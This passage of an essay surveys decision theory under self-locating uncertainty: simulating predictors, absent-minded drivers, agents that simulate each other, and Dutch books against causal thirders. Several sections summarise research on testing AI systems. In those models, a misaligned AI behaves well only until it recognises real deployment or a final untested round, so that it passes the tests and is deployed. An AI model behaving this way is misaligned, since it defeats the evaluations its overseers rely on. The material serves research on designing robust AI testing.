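The answer changes if the AI chooses separately in each run and wants to maximize Bobble's real profit. Suppose Alice always simulates once, and the AI expects its other self to cooperate. Under both SIA and SSA, it has credence 1/2 that it is the simulation. Cooperating gains $25,000 if it is the simulation, because Alice would otherwise walk out, and loses $125,000 if it isn't, so a causal reasoner would defect.

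Here extra simulations help, provided Alice hires the AI only if it cooperates in all of them. With n simulations, cooperation is ratifiable when n × $25,000 is at least $125,000, so Alice needs five. At $7,000 each, they would cost $35,000. She would make only $25,000, so five simulations are worth buying only if they cost less than $5,000 each.

Chen and colleagues' general formula for such tests also gives five. They concentrate on a harder case, in which a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed at all than behave well. If the AI loses as much by behaving well as it gains by behaving badly, it behaves well 25% of the time when it faces one test and 42% of the time when it faces five. Its chance of passing every test falls from 25% with one test to about 1.3% with five. Chen and colleagues treat self-locating credences only as background, assuming a pairing, such as CDT with SIA, that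 lets the agent stick to the plan that looked best in advance.

### Where the anthropic rule enters the bargain

To see what the rule changes when the predictor has incentives too, suppose it gains $100 overall by filling the box for a one-boxer and loses $1,000 by filling it for a two-boxer. When it doesn't simulate the agent, it fills the box anyway, which leaves the agent's thresholds unchanged. Suppose also that the simulation shares the agent's random seed, so the two always make the same choice.

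A simulation now saves the predictor $1,000 whenever it exposes a two-boxer. Each simulation costs $50, so it breaks even if 5% of agents take both boxes. Agents are willing to take either one box or both only if the predictor simulates at exactly their threshold.

| | Agents with SIA | Agents with SSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation rate in equilibrium | 40% | 57.1% |
| Share of agents who two-box | 5% | 5% |
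| Predictor's profit per encounter | $45 | $45 |
| Profit if it could commit to that rate and all one-boxed | $80 | $71.43 |

How often agents two-box depends on the cost of a simulation, while the anthropic rule they use determines how many simulations the predictor runs. The predictor runs more simulations against halfers but earns the same, because each simulation saves as much as it costs. Halfers who two-box lose out, averaging about $829 while halfers who one-box average $1,000. Under SIA, both groups average $1,000. The rule does matter to a predictor that can commit itself, because it must pay for enough simulations to persuade everyone to one-box.

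### Agents that simulate each other

In a later paper, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma a device that shows them a simulation of their own encounter before they choose. A single simulation doesn't get them to cooperate, because agents who have watched it know they are real, so they defect. The simulated agents therefore get the device too and can watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability p. Otherwise, the agents at that level choose without having watched one.

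Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection, and take the payoffs from Dorothea's game: 3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 5 for defecting alone. An agent that has seen only cooperation gives credence 1 − p to being real, in which case defecting gains 2. With credence p it is simulated. The agents further out will then see it defect and do the same, so the real payoff drops from 3 to 2. Cooperating is at least as good when

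p × 1 ≥ (1 − p) × 2

or when p is at least 2/3. The device then runs an average of two simulations per encounter, which would cost $100 at $50 each.

This paper does use self-locating credences, and Kovarik and colleagues show that SIA and SSA with the narrowest reference class agree about them. In any run, at most one level contains an agent that has watched exactly m simulations, so an agent that knows m has no duplicates to count. Kovarik and colleagues exclude SSA with a wider class, which favours shorter runs. If the class contains every level and p is 2/3, an agent that has watched no simulations is about 61% sure that it is real, and it defects. Getting it to cooperate would take a p of about 0.94, which means running nearly 16 simulations on average, at a cost of about $790.

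The arrangement is provably equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with probability p of another round, so it has the same weaknesses. Very unequal outcomes and mutual defection can both be stable. A fixed budget also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who have watched the maximum number of simulations know they are real and defect. Those one level further in then have no reason to cooperate, and so on. For cooperation to survive, the agents must be unsure when the budget will run out.

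### Cheap, coarse simulations

How hard it is to build a convincing simulation depends on how much of the world it has to contain. In an example from the same paper, two donors each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate. The programs see only a list of numbers, so neither could tell a simulation from the real run. If the programs also had to make the payments from their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need to replicate the online banking system.

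Suppose a predictor can run a simulation for $25 instead of $50, but half the time the simulated agent notices a flaw and realises it is simulated. The real agent never sees a flaw. An agent that sees none can rule out half of the possible simulations, so with SIA it takes one box only if q/2 is above 40%. The predictor has to simulate 80% of the time, so the average cost is still $20. A halfer that counts only agents with its own evidence needs q/2 to be above 57%, which is impossible. If its reference class also includes the simulated agents that noticed a flaw, a rate of 89% is enough, at an average cost of $22.22. With FNC, small flaws can even help, since they stop the copy from being an exact duplicate.

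Such flaws also make the forecast less accurate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with clues that a situation is real. An AI that expects to recognise real deployment can behave well until it sees a clear sign of it, so running more tests doesn't make the tester any more likely to catch the AI. The paper leaves the cost of testing to future models.

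Another kind of coarse simulation shows how likely the agent is to cooperate, but not what it will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. They make $20,000 each if it cooperates, and it takes her money if it defects. She can pay $2,000 to learn its probability of cooperating. Once she has paid, she will lend as long as she expects to break even on the loan, so Bob can lower that probability to about 83%. But then she never recovers the $2,000, so she neither simulates nor lends. Cooperation becomes possible again if she can also lend on safer, less profitable terms, because Bob must then offer a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time to get the full loan. This model, too, has no self-locating credences.

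### Whether the agent can believe a promise to simulate

In the predictor's bargain, the ability to commit is worth about $35 to the predictor per encounter with an agent who uses SIA, and $26 per encounter with a halfer. But an agent at the boxes sees the same thing whether or not the predictor keeps its promise. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem in their testing examples by fixing the tester's strategy in advance.

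Chen and colleagues find that if the AI forgets each test, a tester with no power to commit can still screen out misaligned AIs, because it has no wish to deploy one that has just behaved badly. If the AI remembers its tests and the tester hides only how many there will be, testing is useless without commitment. A misaligned AI can behave well until the last possible round, which it knows must be real, so its good behaviour up to then does not show that it is aligned. These tests use no resources, so the tester never has a reason to skip one, but the predictor does have a reason to skip simulations, because they use resources.

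A predictor could remove that reason by paying for its simulations in advance, or by having someone else run them. Kovarik and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party, or cryptographic methods that let the players run the simulation jointly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses secure hardware that deletes information after use, which could assure a tester that an AI has forgotten its earlier tests. It also describes programs that can run only once. An agent built as such a program could rule out being simulated from its own code, and a causal reasoner that was sure of this would take both boxes.

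## Correct credences that still permit defection

A causal reasoner that uses SIA never has a reason to abandon the best plan, but it may also have no reason to abandon a much worse one. Dorothea could stay with any of three policies, including her worst, and a predictor that demanded unanimity could keep an agent one-boxing at a loss. In such cases the reasoner's credences are accurate, and its choice is right given what it expects its copies to do. The problem is that expectation, which neither SIA nor causal decision theory determines.

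### A driver who always takes the first exit

The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the problem by changing the absent-minded driver's payoffs. Taking the first exit is now worth 1, taking the second 0, and driving past both 2. The best plan is to drive past both.

Yet a causal reasoner that expects to exit every time will exit. It knows it is at the first exit, because a driver with that policy never reaches the second. Exiting now is worth 1. If it drove on, it would follow its policy, exit at the second, and get 0.

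If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff, calculated before the drive, is 1 − p + 2p². Under SIA, a driver at an exit calculates that the expected causal gain from continuing rather than exiting is (4p − 1) ÷ (1 + p).

| Chance p of continuing | Advance payoff | SIA credence in the first exit | Causal gain from continuing | Ratifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
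| 0 | 1 | 100% | −1 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 80% | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | +0.67 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | +1.5 | Yes |

A different anthropic principle wouldn't help. A driver who always exits makes only one decision, so halfing also makes the driver certain of being at the first exit. Halfing even makes the good policy slightly harder to reach, because continuing looks better to a halfer only if they expect to continue at least 31% of the time, instead of 25%.

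A causal reasoner with correct credences can still defect because it considers changing its act at one exit while holding its behaviour at the other fixed. Here, continuing helps only if the driver does it at both exits, and a change at a single exit can't bring that about.

Wei Dai thought that permitting the driver to exit was crazy. A causal reasoner can correctly answer that someone who would leave at the second exit does better to leave at the first. But the driver at the second exit would be the same person with the same evidence and goal, so it is hard to see why this person should expect to act so badly there.

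The same thing can happen with a predictor. Suppose it always runs two simulations and fills the box only if both one-box, with M at $1,000 and K at $400. Planning to one-box earns $1,000, compared with $400 for planning to two-box. But an agent that expects its copies to one-box less than 20% of the time takes both boxes, even though it is correctly two-thirds confident that it is being simulated. This problem doesn't arise when a single simulation determines whether the box is filled, because its choice doesn't need to match anyone else's.

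The loss can be total. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a driver who passes up to three identical exits. The third exit pays 6, and every other outcome pays nothing. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 8/9 on average. A driver who always exits gets nothing, but has no causal reason to change, because continuing once and then exiting also gets nothing.

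### Which theories can coordinate

An evidential reasoner with SSA avoids all three traps because it compares whole policies. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first proposed, compares policies more directly. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated in advance, without first updating on where it might be.

CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and updateless choice all accept the best plan, but Wei Dai argued that they differ in which other plans they accept. Updateless choice can coordinate more of an agent's copies than EDT with SSA can, and EDT with SSA can coordinate more than CDT with SIA. Dai was responding to Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment and had suggested that the three were equivalent. Demski then marked the suggestion as incorrect.

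Tewolde and colleagues' running example is a game that separates the three. The agent chooses Left, Centre or Right. After Left, it faces the same choice again without remembering the first. After Right, it chooses between X and Y, and it can tell this choice apart from the earlier one. The payoff is 5 for Left, then Right, then X. It is 1 for Right followed immediately by Y, and 0 for everything else.

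| Policy | Advance payoff | CDT with SIA | EDT with SSA | Updateless choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre, and X if asked | 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Left or Right with equal chance, then X | 1.25 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A causal reasoner that expects to choose Centre sees no gain in choosing Left or Right just once. An evidential reasoner does, because it can consider mixing Left and Right on both occasions. But if it expects to play Right and then Y, it also sees no gain in changing either choice alone, since mixing in Left doesn't help while it plans to choose Y, and switching to X doesn't help if it never chooses Left. It would have to change both parts of its policy together, but they apply in situations it can tell apart.

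Small differences between copies can therefore remove the evidential reasoner's advantage. Suppose the predictor that runs two simulations puts one in a white room and the other in a black room, and assigns the real agent a room of either colour at random. An evidential reasoner in a white room will take both boxes if it expects to take both in a black room and doesn't regard its choice as evidence about what it does there. Tewolde and colleagues prove that when no two agents in the same world have the same evidence, EDT with SSA accepts exactly the same policies as CDT with SIA.

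The reasoner could instead treat its choice in the white room as evidence about its choice in the black one. This would get it out of the trap but expose it to Conitzer's bets on coloured rooms. Because it updates on the colour it sees, it may also favour one overall policy in a white room and another in a black one. Updateless choice has neither problem because it ranks policies before anyone sees a colour. Wei Dai distinguishes an early version of updateless choice, which selects an act for the current observation, from a later one, which selects acts for all observations at once. Dai thinks some problems need the later version.

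### Ways out of a bad policy

The simplest remedy is to have the causal reasoner follow the best of its ratifiable policies. The best policy overall is always ratifiable, so this rule always selects it, as long as the reasoner compares policies by the payoffs expected in advance.

An agent that compares ratifiable policies by its present credences can choose the wrong one. Suppose that on heads an agent chooses alone and gets $1,000 for choosing A, while on tails it and one copy get $800 if both choose B. In advance, always choosing A is worth $500 and always choosing B is worth $400. Both policies are ratifiable under SIA. When the agent faces the choice, however, its credence in tails is 2/3, so it values always choosing A at $333 and always choosing B at $533. It would therefore select B, the worse policy, for the same reason that an evidential reasoner with SIA does.

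A causal reasoner who follows the rule still takes both boxes when the predictor reads genes, because that is the only ratifiable policy, so the rule doesn't turn the reasoner into an evidential one. But the rule's way of choosing among ratifiable policies isn't causal, because it compares what would happen if all the copies changed together, which no copy can bring about. Game theorists often make a similar assumption when they expect players with a common interest to settle on the outcome that is best for everyone. It seems fair to call the rule a view about what a sensible agent should expect of itself, which a causal reasoner can hold but can't derive from causal decision theory.

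Planning ahead needs no such addition. A driver who settles on a plan in the bar causes what happens at both exits, so a causal reasoner there chooses to drive past them. It doesn't have to bind itself, because once it expects to continue, it has a causal reason to continue at each exit. An agent that hears about the two-simulation predictor before being scanned can do the same, because its copies will inherit the plan. An agent that first learns of the problem at the boxes can't, because a resolution it makes there affects only the copy that makes it.

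Some bad policies also stop being ratifiable if the agent allows for its own mistakes. Suppose the driver who wants the third exit thinks there is a 1% chance of accidentally driving on at each exit. Deliberately driving on then has an expected gain of about 0.12, because the driver might be at a later exit or might slip again, so always exiting is no longer ratifiable. The same doubt doesn't change the choice of Wei Dai's driver, who still expects to lose 0.95 by continuing. Changing it would take a doubt of 25%. Lambert and colleagues define several stricter kinds of equilibrium for forgetful players and prove that each always exists. However, no test based on small mistakes can exclude a policy that is strictly better than any single departure from it.

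A reasoner could also start by giving each act a probability of one half, then shift towards whichever looks better. This leads Wei Dai's driver to continue and the agent facing two simulations to take one box. But with ten simulations that must all one-box, an agent with the same prizes takes one box only if it expects each copy to do so at least 70% of the time. Starting from one half, it shifts to two-boxing and gets $400 when $1,000 was available. Both methods are fully causal, since they change only what the reasoner expects of itself, but neither reliably finds the best plan.

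Matters are worse for an agent that can't randomise. Wei Dai's driver is unaffected, because the best plan in that problem involves no chance. But the original absent-minded driver has no ratifiable policy without randomising, and Cooper and colleagues note that in some problems the only ratifiable policies let somebody take the agent's money. In such cases, an agent that tries to choose the best ratifiable policy either has none to choose or chooses one that loses. Planning ahead can still work, but the plan now has to bind the agent, because it will want to do something else when it reaches the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their case of the two boxes for sale to a series of choices over time in which a causal reasoner is certain to lose money.

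### The difficulty of finding good policies

An agent with sensible expectations but limited computing power may still end up with a poor policy, because good policies can be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given advance payoff. Choosing the best ratifiable policy is therefore no easier than finding the best policy directly.

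Finding some ratifiable policy is easier. The table combines both papers' results on the difficulty for a single forgetful agent. High precision means the permitted error may be exponentially small relative to the size of the problem. With moderate precision, the error shrinks only polynomially.

| What the agent has to find | High precision | Moderate precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether any plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
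| A policy that EDT with SSA accepts | PLS-complete | Fast |
| A policy that CDT with SIA accepts | CLS-complete | Fast |

PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by making one improvement after another until no more are possible, though this may take extremely long. CLS contains those that it can also solve by following a continuous slope, and most researchers believe CLS is a smaller class. The evidential results assume a fixed limit on the number of acts available in each situation. Without that limit, the evidential problem probably cannot be solved quickly, even at moderate precision.

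It is also easy to check whether a policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner, who only has to compare the available acts one by one. An evidential reasoner also has to consider every mixture of acts, because a mixture can be better than any of its components, as in the game with Left and Right.

The gap widens when the predictor has something to gain or lose and so becomes a second player. A causal equilibrium then always exists, and Tewolde and colleagues show that finding one is about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. An evidential equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is in a class of problems that most researchers think is harder than NP. So the weak condition that lets a causal reasoner settle for a bad policy also makes a policy easier to find. That tradeoff can be worthwhile in practice,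 as it was on the large testing problem where the search for the best plan ran out of time.

### A Dutch book against causal thirders

Hitchcock's Dutch book works against causal halfers and Briggs's works against evidential thirders, so causal thirders seemed safe. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs one against causal thirders in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty.

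This is consistent with the results that favour SIA. Conitzer's guarantee that causal thirders choose well covers only additive games, so a Dutch book against them must use a non-additive game, such as one where a bet's value depends on what Beauty does at another waking.

Korzukhin argues that causal decision theory fails because it lets an agent's choice depend on the value of outcomes the agent knows are impossible. This can happen in a simpler case than a Dutch book. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake on both Monday and Tuesday, won't remember Monday when she wakes on Tuesday, and can press a button each time. Never pressing it costs nothing, pressing it on both days costs $1, and pressing it on only one day costs $10. If she expects to press it every time, she reasons that not pressing it now would cost her $10, so she presses it and loses $1. She is sure that she won't press it exactly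 once, yet the $10 penalty for doing so determines her choice. SIA and SSA both give each day a credence of one half, so the loss doesn't depend on which principle she uses. The worthless second exit has the same effect on Wei Dai's driver.

A causal reasoner can answer that the penalty is relevant because she would in fact suffer it if she alone held back. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, which predates Korzukhin's paper, makes this point about two causal reasoners who are exploited as a pair. Each opens a box and together they lose money, but either would have faced an expected loss of $15 if she alone had left her box shut. A Dutch book is supposed to show that an agent values the same thing in inconsistent ways, but the post argues that this one shows only that the other person was also going to open a box. The reply is more convincing for two people than for one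 person on two days, because Beauty's other self has exactly her reasons. If Beauty thought the penalty a poor reason to press, so would her other self.

Korzukhin concludes that Beauty should be a halfer, because bookmakers can exploit thirders whether they reason causally or evidentially. Korzukhin also concludes that she shouldn't reason causally, because bookmakers can exploit causal reasoners whether they are halfers or thirders. Together these conclusions favour evidential choice with SSA. But evidential halfers can lose to Conitzer's bets on coloured rooms. Each of the four pairings of credence and decision theory therefore loses to some set of bets, so counting Dutch books can't show which credence is right. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, knowing all the bets, is safe from them all because one of the policies it compares is to refuse every bet.
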